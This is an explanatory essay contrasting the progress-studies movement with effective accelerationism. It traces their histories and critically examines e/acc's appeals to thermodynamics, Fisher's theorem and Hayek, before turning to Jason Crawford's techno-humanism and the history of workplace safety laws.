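# How the Progress Movement Differs from Effective Accelerationism on AI

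## What are the progress movement and effective accelerationism?

The progress movement (progress studies) is a loose community of economists, writers, company founders and policy researchers who study why living standards rise and want to make them rise faster. The economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison named it in 2019. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement whose followers want AI and markets to develop as fast as possible. A few pseudonymous users of Twitter (now X) launched it in 2022.

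People in both movements want more technology sooner and oppose degrowth, the programme of deliberately shrinking production and consumption, usually on environmental grounds. They are also interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AGI is central to e/acc but is one subject among many for the progress movement. The progress movement grew out of economics and policy writing, while e/acc grew out of late-night voice chats among frustrated engineers.

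### The progress movement since 2019

Cowen warned in his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*, years before the movement had a name, that the American economy had begun to plateau. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, describes several groups that tech workers split into after the public turned on their industry in the 2010s. Some tried to make amends for social media, some drifted to the New Right, and some took up San Francisco city politics. Others read Cowen's book and concluded that America had stopped valuing technological progress.

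In July 2019 Cowen and Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, published "We Need a New Science of Progress" in *The Atlantic*. By progress they meant "the combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. Cowen excerpted the passage on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *We need a new science of progress* (2019). The two conceded that plenty of scholars already studied parts of the subject, but complained that the work was scattered. In their example, someone who wants to know how to identify and train the most talented students has to look through psychometrics, sociology, anthropology, education research and economics, whose researchers may never attend the same conferences or publish in the same journals. They proposed "Progress Studies" to gather such work into one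 field, with the deeper goal of speeding progress up.

Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference* after the first Progress Conference, recalled that the idea initially met a mostly negative reaction. Critics disliked the word "progress" because it might rank some cultures and eras above others, and they pointed out that historians already studied progress. Cowen replied to the second criticism on Marginal Revolution, saying that the article discussed its antecedents in at least nine paragraphs. Alexander thinks the critics misunderstood what kind of thing progress studies was. In a passage that the Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2026* page reprints, he compares it to gender studies, where the studying is the nucleus of a network of scientists, activists, entrepreneurs and journalists who want radical change. That seems right,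 and it helps explain why a proposal for an academic discipline led to a magazine, a think tank and a conference.

The first results were a Twitter list, a Slack group and a newsletter by the economist Matt Clancy, all of which Collison lists on his website. Organisations with staff followed. Sam Bowman, Saloni Dattani, Ben Southwood and Nick Whitaker started the online magazine *Works in Progress* in 2020, and Stripe's publishing arm bought it in 2022. In 2021 Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose projects include a partnership with the US National Science Foundation to test new ways of funding research. A related movement, "abundance", developed alongside the progress movement. Its best-known advocates are the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, and its supporters concentrate on removing the institutional obstacles to housing,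 clean energy and public works.

Jason Crawford did much of the organising. He had spent 18 years as a software engineer, engineering manager and startup founder, according to *Jason Crawford*, a speaker profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. He began The Roots of Progress as a blog in 2017, went full-time on it around the time of the *Atlantic* article, and turned it into a nonprofit in 2021. Now called the Roots of Progress Institute, it spends much of its effort on training people. Its newsletter, The Roots of Progress, reported that 41 writers joined the fourth cohort of its blog-building fellowship in 2026, and that 30 high-school students joined a new summer programme on progress in medicine. Crawford has also written *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, whose publisher is MIT Press. He uses "techno-humanism" to mean a philosophy in which technology is good because it serves human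 life.

The institute also runs the annual Progress Conference, held since 2024 at Lighthaven in Berkeley, California. More than 350 people attended the second conference, according to the Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2025*. The keynote speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Michael Kratsios, an adviser to the US president on science and technology. The institute scheduled the third conference for 8–11 October 2026 and planned for about 400 invited guests. Seven other organisations joined as hosts, including the Institute for Progress and *Works in Progress*, according to the Roots of Progress Institute's announcement.

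The 2026 programme gives a fair idea of the movement's range. Its tracks included human talent (covering education, immigration and fertility), AI and robotics, and security and resilience, which grouped AI safety with pandemic preparedness and supply chains. It also scheduled talks on terraforming Mars and family-friendly urban design. The listed speakers included Dmitri Dolgov of the self-driving car company Waymo, the biologist Kevin Esvelt and the California state senator Scott Wiener.

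### Effective accelerationism since 2022

E/acc grew out of late-night discussions on Twitter Spaces, a voice-chat feature, early in the Covid pandemic. The participants were an engineer who tweeted as Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, and a handful of other users. Asparouhova writes in The New Atlantis that many of them worked for large technology companies whose ambitions they found timid, and that they used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. Jezos later recalled his thinking: "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes."

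In May 2022, four accounts (@BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle) published a newsletter that is the earliest known statement of effective accelerationism (e/acc). Jezos announced the movement in a tweet that month and has since admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost".

The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) combines accelerationism and effective altruism (EA). The British philosopher Nick Land did the most to shape accelerationism, a body of thought about capitalism as a force that remakes society by its own momentum. The word "effective" is a jab at EA, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do the most good. E/acc's main opponent is the part of EA that prioritizes existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. E/acc's followers call people who want to slow AI down "decels"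 or "doomers".

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July 2022. They argued from thermodynamics and evolution that people should help intelligence and markets grow and not try to steer that growth from above. They described the piece as quickly assembled notes from public and private conversations and credited an earlier "original post" by a user called Swarthy. Although rough, it became the text newcomers turn to. It names an end point, the technocapital singularity, towards which markets and machine intelligence supposedly drive each other.

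The Twitter Spaces that Jezos and bayeslord hosted drew fewer than ten listeners at first, but by late 2023 they drew up to 10,000, several times a week, according to The Free Press. Two events in between partly explain the growth. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter's first thousand or so signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Asparouhova reads e/acc's rise as a reaction to technologists worrying in public about their own work.

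Supporters joined by adding "e/acc" to their names or biographies on Twitter. The Irish Times (2023) named the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, among the prominent people who did so during 2023. Andreessen, who published his Techno-Optimist Manifesto that October, also called Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism", a phrase quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). In November, a few hours after OpenAI held an event for developers some blocks away, several hundred people filled a three-storey San Francisco nightclub for an e/acc party. The musician Grimes played a DJ set, and Roose, in *The Automation Race*, described the crowd as mostly young and mostly male. There were also smaller meetings, and The Independent mentions one of about 65 people that included startup founders and investors. People outside the industry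 began to notice e/acc later in November, when OpenAI dismissed and then reinstated Altman as chief executive and reporters looked for the factions behind the dispute. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, an essay hostile to both EA and e/acc, dates e/acc's entry into the mainstream to that episode.

In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed, against his will, that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A voice analysis by forensic specialists at the University of Colorado Denver supported the match. Fortune (2023) reported that few people had known his identity until then. By 29 December Verdon had given a long interview under his own name to the podcaster Lex Fridman.

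By his own account, Verdon had left his corporate job after three years, sold his car, moved back in with his parents and borrowed money to start a company. His startup, Extropic, designs a new kind of chip for running AI models and has raised about $14 million in seed funding, according to Reason. E/acc's best-known advocate therefore has a business that stands to gain from heavier use of AI, though that doesn't settle whether he is right. He has kept the persona, and a May 2026 event listing, Deep Tech Week's *Beff Jezos*, still bills him under it.

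### Who can speak for either one

The progress movement is made up of institutions with offices and paid staff that publish under their own names, employ editors, select fellows and sell conference sponsorships at $5,000 to $150,000. E/acc has accounts, memes, a newsletter, a few manifestos and occasional parties. Extropic is Verdon's company, not an arm of the movement. Studio Dirt noted in a piece on Verdon's unmasking that followers of e/acc describe it as leaderless, although his account had 67,100 followers at the time and had done more than most to spread the memes. Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, prefers the term "meta philosophy". Asparouhova, who is sympathetic, wrote in The New Atlantis that e/acc, at least in its form at the time, was not "a prescriptive movement with an agenda".

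Neither movement has a membership list. The closest equivalent in the progress movement is an invitation to its conference in Berkeley, but guests don't have to share a doctrine. The organisers write that their speakers may disagree, "sometimes vehemently", about how to reach the future they want. The political analyst Ruy Teixeira, who attended in 2025, found more political variety there than among abundance advocates, with many guests who leaned right or libertarian. Attendees also disagree about AI, and some have mixed views. Most of those Alexander talked to in 2024 worried about its safety but, in his telling, "continued to awkwardly support AI anyway". The Roots of Progress Institute reprints both accounts on its conference page, which suggests that it accepts this variety.

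Adherence to e/acc is a matter of self-description. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a blogger looks for reasons not to call himself an e/acc, finds none, and adopts the label. Followers split roughly evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll.

Generalizing about what e/acc believes is risky, because people who use the label, such as Tan and Verdon, need not agree on what it means. In an exchange reproduced in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), Tan told a critic that he was a moderate Democrat and that e/acc was nonpartisan, adding, "We care deeply for creating as much human abundance as possible." A progress writer could have written the same sentence. But *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* says e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", meaning that minds need not stay in living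 bodies. The *Notes* describes only "parts of e/acc" as post-humanist, with Beff as the example.

Claims about what either movement wants therefore need to be attributed to a person or a text. For the progress movement this is usually easy, because Crawford, Cowen and the institutions sign what they publish. For e/acc, the *Notes* is the best single source because two of the founders wrote it, but it can't show what the many people who adopted the label in 2023 had in mind.

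| | Progress movement | Effective accelerationism |
|---|---|---|
| Founding text | "We Need a New Science of Progress", *The Atlantic*, July 2019 | The newsletter of May 2022 and the *Notes* of July 2022 |
| Leading figures | Tyler Cowen, Patrick Collison, Jason Crawford | Guillaume Verdon ("Beff Jezos") and bayeslord; Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan as endorsers |
| Institutions | Roots of Progress Institute, *Works in Progress*, Institute for Progress, the annual Progress Conference | No formal ones; X accounts, Twitter Spaces and a newsletter |
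| Stated goal | Cowen and Collison: understand how progress happens and speed it up | Jezos and bayeslord: hasten the technocapital singularity |

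## Does e/acc's argument from physics and markets hold up?

Jezos and bayeslord subtitled *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* "A physics-first view", and their bullet points run from the origin of life to the regulation of AI. Two terms from physics carry much of the argument. Free energy is energy that can still do useful work, such as the energy in sunlight or petrol. Entropy rises when free energy turns into heat and spreads out, a process physicists call dissipation. The bullet points are loosely joined, but they add up to an argument in seven steps:

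1. Matter rearranges itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, and futures in which it does more of this are exponentially more likely.
2. Life began this way. Evolution is a special case, because things that copy themselves use up free energy faster.
3. Intelligence is the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale. It lets living things spot patterns that lead them to resources.
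4. States, companies and other groups are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Under capitalism, resources typically flow to the ones that are useful to civilisation.
5. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence, which keeps reshaping civilisation so that it finds more energy and grows.
6. Central control of such a system fails, because no planner can observe or model it well enough and because planners suppress the variation that adaptation needs.
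7. People should therefore let markets find the uses of new technologies, AI included, and speed the process towards the technocapital singularity.

E/acc's earlier founding posts added that nobody can stop this process. That idea has persisted, and Mother Jones reports that fans of e/acc regard faster profit-driven innovation as both a moral good and inevitable. The *Notes* are more cautious. Jezos and bayeslord write there of a "thermodynamic bias" towards smarter civilisations, and other forces can overcome a bias.

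### What e/acc took from Nick Land

The fifth step comes from Land, as does the phrase "technocapital singularity." A footnote in the *Notes* attributes the view of capitalism as a form of intelligence to his "original founding text for accelerationism." According to Turing Church, that text also appears in *Fanged Noumena*, a collection of his writings from 1987 to 2007.

Jezos and bayeslord changed the mood and the foundations of Land's accelerationism. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* quotes a summary of Land's outlook in which industrial technology has a goal of its own, a future of ever more advanced technology "with humans becoming extinct or irrelevant". The essay suggests that this outlook reflects hatred of the human condition. The *Notes* optimistically predicts greater and smarter civilisations that spread to the stars, even if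 (in a strand of e/acc that includes Jezos) the minds in them are no longer biological. It also bases its whole argument on Jeremy England's physics, which came after the writings in Land's collection. Older accelerationists were unimpressed. Xenogothic, the blog of one of them, recalls that many immediately recognised e/acc as "a centrist accelerationism" and thought its followers should be embarrassed by the description.

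The friendlier version needs more justification than Land's. In Land's account, the process leaves humans behind, so he doesn't have to show that it is good for them. Jezos and bayeslord recommend the process, so they need a reason to think that whatever wins is worth having, and they look for one in thermodynamics.

### What the Crooks relation compares

The *Notes* derives its first step from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", but no single theorem goes by that name. The Jarzynski equality and the Crooks relation are two closely related results from the late 1990s, and the fluctuation-dissipation theorem is an older result about systems near equilibrium. The Crooks relation matters most here because England built on it.

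The chemist Gavin Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, explained it with a gas in a cylinder. The walls let heat through, so the surroundings hold the temperature steady. Someone pushes the piston in at a constant speed. The molecules move differently each time, so the amount of entropy produced, ω, varies from run to run. The reverse process starts with the compressed gas at rest, and the piston moves out at the same speed. Crooks proved that

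P(forward run produces +ω) / P(reverse run produces −ω) = exp(ω)

If ω is 10, in units where Boltzmann's constant equals 1, the ratio is about 22,000. The formula holds however violently the piston moves, as long as the microscopic motion is reversible in a technical sense. *Thermodynamic work in the quantum regime* (2026) reports that experimenters have confirmed it in settings ranging from RNA folding to single-electron devices.

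The physics that e/acc starts from is sound. But the Crooks relation compares a process with the same process run backwards, such as compression with expansion. It explains why smoke doesn't flow back down a chimney, but e/acc's argument requires a way to rank different possible futures, which the relation doesn't provide.

A move can be much more likely than its reverse and still be less likely than another move that produces less entropy, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a system in state A can move to B, producing 10 units of entropy, or to C, producing 5. The move to B is then exp(10) times as likely as its reverse, and the move to C is exp(5) times as likely as its reverse. Suppose also that a high energy barrier separates A from B, so that within a given time a system in B would return to A with probability exp(−20), while a system in C would return with probability exp(−8). Multiplying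 each ratio by its return probability gives a chance of exp(−10), or about 0.00005, of reaching B and exp(−3), or about 0.05, of reaching C. The system is roughly 1,100 times as likely to reach C, even though moving to B produces twice as much entropy.

In *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, Marsh (2022) makes the same point about England's work and credits it to an anonymous referee. A path that absorbs work is more likely than its own reversal, but not necessarily more likely than a completely different path from the same starting point.

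### What England's theory adds

England did go beyond Crooks and compare rival futures. His idea, dissipative adaptation, is that driven matter (matter that an outside force keeps doing work on) tends to settle into arrangements that have absorbed and dissipated energy well. For example, a weight on a spring swings widely and absorbs a lot of energy when shaken at its natural frequency, but absorbs little at other frequencies. A large collection of particles has many possible arrangements, each with its own natural frequencies. Arrangements whose frequencies match the shaking absorb more energy, which can carry the particles over barriers into new arrangements. Once that energy has left as heat, it can't carry them back.

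The paper on which e/acc relies is by Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*. They consider a system that starts in one condition and could end up in either of two others, II or III, after a fixed time. With some simplifying assumptions, they arrive at

ln [P(II) / P(III)] = Δ ln Ω + ln [R(II) / R(III)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where each Δ means the value for II minus the value for III. If the right-hand side is positive, II is the likelier outcome. The terms are:

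- **Ω, disorder.** This is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome. More arrangements make it likelier, as in ordinary thermodynamics.
- **R, accessibility.** This is the chance of the process running backwards to the start. It sounds odd that easy reversal should help, but a low barrier speeds up travel in both directions.
- **Ψ, average dissipation.** This is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, divided by the temperature.
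- **Φ, fluctuation.** This reflects how much that heat varies between one route and another. Erratic dissipation counts against an outcome.

Jezos and bayeslord kept Ψ, the average dissipation, and dropped the other terms. Perunov and colleagues explicitly rule this out. They write that their theory does not predict that following the paths with the greatest average dissipation will lead to a likely outcome, because the fluctuations, Φ, can be just as large. They also note that much of the heat in a driven system can come from "futile cycles", in which the system returns to where it began. In these cycles Ψ and Φ cancel exactly, so the dissipation does not push the system toward any outcome.

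Their own demonstration shows how much must stay fixed for dissipation alone to determine which outcome is likelier. A particle sits in the middle of three energy wells, with equal barriers on either side. An outside force then moves the left well and its barrier up and down together, so that getting back to the middle is equally hard from either side. When the left barrier dips, the particle is likelier to hop left, and the hop releases heat because the left well is also low. With a barrier ten times the thermal energy, a leftward hop when the left barrier is lowest is exp(5), or about 148, times as likely as a rightward one, and the extra dissipation accounts for the whole difference. But the three physicists say they contrived the setup to keep the return probability equal, a condition that nothing enforces in a pond or an economy.

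Other work on driven systems gives e/acc some support. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a review of how cells use energy, concludes from England's results that systems are more likely to follow trajectories with higher dissipation, so "exponentially favors" overstates a claim that physicists do make. *Dissipation-driven selection in non-equilibrium chemical networks* (2019) found a version of the effect in simple models of chemical reactions with a temperature difference across them. The molecular states on the fastest reaction pathways, which also dissipate energy fastest, became the most common. But the selection came from the reaction rates, and a follow-up, *Dissipation-driven selection under finite diffusion* (2021), found that when molecules spread more slowly, the selection could strengthen or switch to a different state. Marsh also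 cites a simulation by England and two colleagues of a toy chemical system in which absorbed work did drive irreversible change, but the system ended up worse at absorbing work than before.

In *Entropy and Frenesy*, the physicist Christian Maes (2026) generalizes this dependence on rates. He uses "frenesy" for how busily a system jumps between states, whatever the direction, and proposes that this activity selects among the structures that dissipation makes possible. He compares this to a flute, which needs a stream of air to sound. The air excites a range of frequencies, and the pipe and its open holes determine which note survives. Maes presents the essay partly as a manifesto, and he admits that one of his mechanical examples still needs an explicit calculation. His more basic point is less speculative. Knowing that a system produces entropy isn't enough to predict which structure it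 will form.

The *Notes* also applies the theory to the universe, whose "will" e/acc proposes to follow. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a critic of e/acc who accepts England's derivation, argues that the theory doesn't fit the universe. England assumes a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at a steady temperature while an outside force does work on it. A continually shaken Petri dish and the sunlit Earth meet these conditions, but the observable universe doesn't, since as far as anyone knows nothing outside supplies it with free energy.

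Even where the assumptions hold, dissipation is a poor indicator of life. A tree turns sunlight into heat, but bare soil would do the same if the tree were gone. The LessWrong post also points out that Mercury, which is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, receives roughly the same total solar energy and has no life. These rough comparisons ignore how much light each surface reflects, but correcting for that wouldn't change the conclusion. If entropy were the measure of success, black holes would beat every civilisation. The post cites 2010 estimates in which the horizon at the edge of the observable universe has the most entropy, supermassive black holes come second, and stars have about 44 orders of magnitude less than the horizon. Throwing a batch of nutrients into a stellar black hole would produce far more entropy than using it to grow bacteria for any number of generations.

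England himself made large claims at first. In a Quanta article reprinted by Scientific American, he said that the origin and evolution of life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill". According to a summary on MIT News, Wired later reported that two of his computer experiments appeared to support the thesis but that its implications for real life remained speculative. England does not seem to have commented publicly on e/acc, but he has objected to another attempt to draw a worldview from his equations. Dan Brown put a physicist named Jeremy England into his 2017 novel *Origin*, and a Phillips Exeter Academy profile says that England wrote a column in *The Wall Street Journal* disputing the character's role, which was "to demonstrate that science has made God irrelevant." England is an observant Jew and thought that Brown had misunderstood what the research implied for religion,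 according to *Torah and the Thermodynamics of Life* in Jewish Review of Books.

### Fisher's theorem and the winners of evolution

Jezos and bayeslord's second scientific argument for free markets comes from biology. They cite the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. As the *Notes* puts it, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. "Fitness" means reproductive success, and variance measures how widely it is spread around the average. In the simplest case, where offspring are always the same type as their parents and each type's fitness stays constant, the rise in average fitness over one generation equals the variance divided by the average.

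Suppose a population has 50 microbes of a slower type, which leave 1.0 descendants each on average, and 50 of a faster type, which leave 1.2. The mean fitness is 1.1, and both types lie 0.1 away from it, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The theorem predicts that the mean will rise by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. Counting descendants gives the same answer. The slower microbes leave 50 and the faster ones leave 60, so the faster type makes up 60 of the 110 descendants, and the new mean is 1.109.

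This calculation would give the same numbers whether the faster-reproducing microbes fixed nitrogen for crops or caused plague. The same is true of companies, if we treat growth as reproduction. A company might grow at 1.2 because its product is better, or because it saves money by dumping waste into a river. Companies also fit the theorem badly because they merge, change course and copy their rivals, so they don't reliably pass on their traits. The fourth step of e/acc's argument, that resources typically flow to whatever is useful to civilisation, therefore needs support from economics rather than from Fisher's theorem.

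The theorem also doesn't show that more variance is better. If a sickly type of fitness 0.6 replaces the slower microbes, the variance jumps from 0.01 to 0.09, and the mean rises by 0.1 in a generation, eleven times as fast as before. But it rises only from 0.9 to 1.0, while the original population has already reached 1.109. Variation helps in the long run only if it includes something better than what is already there. A defender of e/acc can fairly reply that nobody knows in advance which variant will be better, so a society has to try many. That is a good argument, but it rests on human ignorance rather than on Fisher's theorem.

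Jezos and bayeslord try to show that the winners will matter morally. They say there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligence (highly capable machines with no inner experience) because conscious intelligence will have a thermodynamic and evolutionary advantage. They don't say where this advantage would come from. No term in England's equation represents consciousness, and fitness is measured only by descendants. If experience used energy without making a machine more capable, selection would work against it. The assertion matters because a universe full of efficient machines that feel nothing would meet every physical condition in the argument, yet few people would call it a success.

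### From "likely" to "good"

The philosopher David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that facts about how things are can't establish how things ought to be without a premise about value. The LessWrong post gives the example of infant mortality. For most of history a large share of infants died of natural causes, and nobody now treats that as a reason to let them die. Even if thermodynamics did favour fast-growing civilisations, people could still ask whether to go along with it.

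The value premise enters the *Notes* when the wording changes from entropy to utility, with no step in the argument connecting the two. Near the beginning, successful matter captures free energy and converts it "to more entropy". By the time Jezos and bayeslord reach the "will of the universe", civilisations are converting free energy "to utility". Entropy is a physical quantity, and lighting a fire is enough to increase it, whereas utility means something like usefulness, which has to be usefulness to someone.

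A follower of e/acc could try to get from facts to values by arguing that people absorb their values from their culture, and that cultures compete, so the values that last will be those that help their cultures grow. But this only predicts which values people will hold. A culture of conquest might well outgrow its peaceful neighbours, but that would give them no reason to conclude that conquest was right.

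The better reply is to state the value openly. Jezos and bayeslord call life and intelligence a "very special state of matter" that people should try to maintain and spread, and many people who don't know the physics would agree. With that premise, the argument no longer breaks Hume's rule, but it depends little on physics. Anyone who thinks life is worth spreading would want to spread it even if thermodynamics were against it, and the open questions become practical ones about whether faster AI and freer markets would help. It is also possible to accept the value without e/acc's physics. The blogger at Turing Church agrees that people should align themselves with the will of the universe, but suspects that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, "perhaps very different from today's physics".

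If nobody can stop the process, as e/acc claims, it's also hard to see why it needs a movement. The LessWrong post remarks that a person thrown out of an aircraft can't usually choose whether to obey gravity, so if people have a choice about acceleration, the universe's preference for it can't be very strong. Marxists who believed that capitalism would collapse under its own laws faced much the same question about why workers should organise.

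E/acc could reply that the end point is fixed but the date is open, and the *Notes* does speak of hastening the singularity's arrival. But then e/acc has to show that arriving sooner is better than arriving later and better prepared, and it can't show that from physics. E/acc could also reply that the process works through people, so its own campaigning is part of how it happens. That may be true, but the same would be true of campaigns for a pause.

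The most sensible reply is to drop the claim of inevitability. The investor Joe Lonsdale, introducing Verdon on his podcast, describes e/acc as "a cultural counterforce" to movements that sow distrust of technology. He argues that societies tend to work towards the stories they tell themselves. As evidence, he says that inspiring science fiction came before the space age and that attitudes to technology soured as the genre turned dystopian. The timing alone can't show which caused which. But if stories can slow technology down, e/acc has a reason to campaign, and its opponents have real power over what happens.

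Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* accuses the movement of subordinating human dignity to "a technological imperative framed as inevitable". "Authoritarian" is an odd word for a movement that devotes a third of its founding text to attacking central control. The complaint about inevitability is fairer, because people who believe the outcome is settled have little reason to listen to those who want a different one.

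### The argument from dispersed knowledge

The strongest part of the *Notes* is the attack on central control, which doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Jezos and bayeslord say that planners work with crude models of an intervention's effects. Society is a chaotic system that planners see only in part, and it changes as they observe it. Information degrades as it passes up a hierarchy, and if the people at the top are corrupt, everything below them suffers. Even total surveillance wouldn't help, in their view, because planners would still have to reduce what they saw to models a human can understand.

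Much of this is close to an argument that the economist Friedrich Hayek made in 1945. The knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows things about a particular place, trade or moment that no central office could collect. Prices let them coordinate anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users cut back without needing to know why. The record of centrally planned economies in the twentieth century gives this argument considerable support. The argument also applies to new technologies, because neither regulators nor inventors can know early on how people will end up using an invention.

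Prices carry information about what buyers and sellers want, but they don't reflect harm to anyone else unless a law or a court adds its cost. Without that, they would leave out the damage to the river in the earlier example. Hayek's reasoning is also a stronger argument against detailed planning than against simple rules. An official who sets output targets for a thousand factories needs far more knowledge than one who makes a company pay for the damage it causes.

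If society is too chaotic for anyone to predict what a regulation will do, it's also too chaotic for anyone to predict that an unregulated race to build AI will end well. The *Notes* partly concedes this when it describes e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". Markets have a good record as a way of finding things out, which is a reason for some confidence, but they work by trial and error. When a restaurant fails, its owners lose money and the next restaurateur learns something. If one company's error could do permanent damage to everyone, there might be no next trial. People who worry about existential risk think that advanced AI could lead to errors of this kind. They may be wrong, but the argument from dispersed knowledge gives no reason to think so.

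The objection that planners depend on human-readable models gets weaker as AI improves, because a planner with a powerful AI would no longer need models that humans can follow. That is awkward for a movement that wants machines to outthink people. One reply is that the economy would be full of AI too, and would become harder to plan at the same pace. That could well be right, but it's a guess, because planners' AI and the economy are both changing fast.

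The physics and biology in e/acc's theory also give no reason to treat a company that builds AI as part of the adaptive process and a government that restrains it as an obstacle. Jezos and bayeslord list states alongside companies as meta-organisms, and states, with their regulators and courts, came out of the same competition. In a side note to the *Notes*, they imagine an archipelago of "network states", online communities with their own systems of government, competing for members and capital until several workable models emerge. Some of those communities might choose strict rules for AI and attract people who wanted them, which would count as useful variation by the theory's own standard.

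## What does the progress movement mean by progress, and on what evidence?

Jason Crawford starts with what people want, whereas e/acc's founders start with what physics makes likely and have trouble getting from there to what people should want. In *Progress, humanism, agency* (The Roots of Progress), he names three ideas he thinks the progress movement shares.

One belief shared across the progress movement is that progress has been real. Material living standards have risen enormously over the past 200 years or so, a rise that the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey calls "the Great Fact". People in the movement disagree about how much pollution, war and inequality to set against this rise, but they agree that the rise itself was very good.

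Another is humanism, which makes human well-being the measure of whether a change counts as progress. In *Chapter 3, Ode to Man* of his manifesto, Crawford borrows a definition of well-being from the psychologist Steven Pinker that goes beyond material comfort to include health, freedom, love and "richness of experience". Crawford puts improving people's lives ahead of preserving nature or tradition when they conflict.

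The last is agency, people's ability to choose and shape their future. On this view, more progress is possible but not guaranteed. Crawford calls the opposite belief fatalism.

Crawford's techno-humanism follows from these ideas. The Roots of Progress Institute's *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* treats science, technology and industry as good, but "not in themselves", so their value depends on what they do for people. By this standard, a new machine that left people sicker, lonelier or less free would be a failure, however clever its design. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* has no such test, because Beff Jezos and bayeslord treat the growth of intelligence and civilisation as the goal.

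So far, the manifesto is a series of 21 online essays, which Freethink also published. Crawford finished the series in October 2025, and The Roots of Progress' *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto, wrapup and publishing announcement* gave early 2027 as the expected release date for the revised book. A bookseller now lists it under a new title, *The Progress Manifesto*, with a publication date of 4 May 2027.

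Crawford admits that his three ideas partly describe the movement and partly reflect what he would like it to believe. He also says they are enough to motivate the study of progress, which is doubtful, because someone can accept all three and still have other priorities. Clara Collier, an effective altruist who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, debated him in 2024 in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* She agreed that technological progress is the greatest thing ever to happen to humanity. But she also thinks the most effective charities save a life for about every $3,000 they receive, so she wants good evidence before spending money on innovation instead.

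### How factories became safe

Crawford began with case studies because he knew little about industrial history. In Lux Capital's *Jason Crawford on The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, an interview from early 2025, he said he had once believed that steel was basically an invention of the Industrial Revolution. In one of his first popular essays, he asked why the bicycle was invented so late, when wheels and gears had existed for centuries. A later essay, The Roots of Progress' *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, explains how factories became safe and shows how he draws a general lesson from historical detail.

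Between July 1906 and June 1907, work accidents killed 526 people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, 195 of them in steel mills. Machines had exposed blades and gears, and high walkways had no railings. Managers and workers alike blamed accidents on carelessness. The law made this view easy for employers to hold, because a company owed nothing if the injured worker had been at all negligent, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if the danger was an expected part of the job. By one estimate, only one in eight workers who sued received anything.

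Reformers and journalists publicised the deaths, and during the 1910s most US states passed workers' compensation laws, an idea that Germany had adopted in 1884. The laws made employers owe a fixed payment for each kind of injury, whoever was at fault. A death that had once cost a company hundreds of dollars now cost it a few thousand, and some insurance premiums rose fivefold. Companies responded by hiring safety engineers, who put guards on machines and invented locks that stopped a machine from starting without its guard. They also reversed power levers so that an accidental knock would switch a machine off instead of on.

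Injuries in the steel industry fell from 80.8 per million hours worked in 1907 to 9.7 in 1939. In cement they fell from 97.0 in 1909 to 4.3 in 1939. Some of the improvement came from shorter hours and lower staff turnover, since new workers have more accidents. Mark Aldrich, the economist whose history Crawford relies on, estimates that safety work alone cut injury rates by 3.7 per cent a year from 1926 to 1945, or by about half in total.

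Crawford concludes that lawmakers should put a price on harm and let companies find the cheapest way to avoid it. He doubts that officials could have done as well by writing detailed rules. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* supports the case for pricing harm, crediting the sharp rise in the cost of accidents with starting their long decline. But it also describes a detailed rule that seems to have helped. In 1893 Congress ordered railways to fit air brakes and automatic couplers, so that men no longer had to step between moving wagons to join them. Deaths from coupling fell from 1.73 per thousand trainmen a year around 1890 to 0.78 in 1901. The railways had started fitting the equipment before the law, because it also raised productivity, so Congress deserves only part of the credit.

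Compensation laws improved safety at companies whose costs depended on their safety record. Aldrich also found that the laws had little effect on small companies, which paid much the same insurance premium whatever their record, so these employers needed some other pressure to improve. After the Second World War trade unions became more important to safety, and he thinks the federal agencies created in 1970 have, on balance, helped too.

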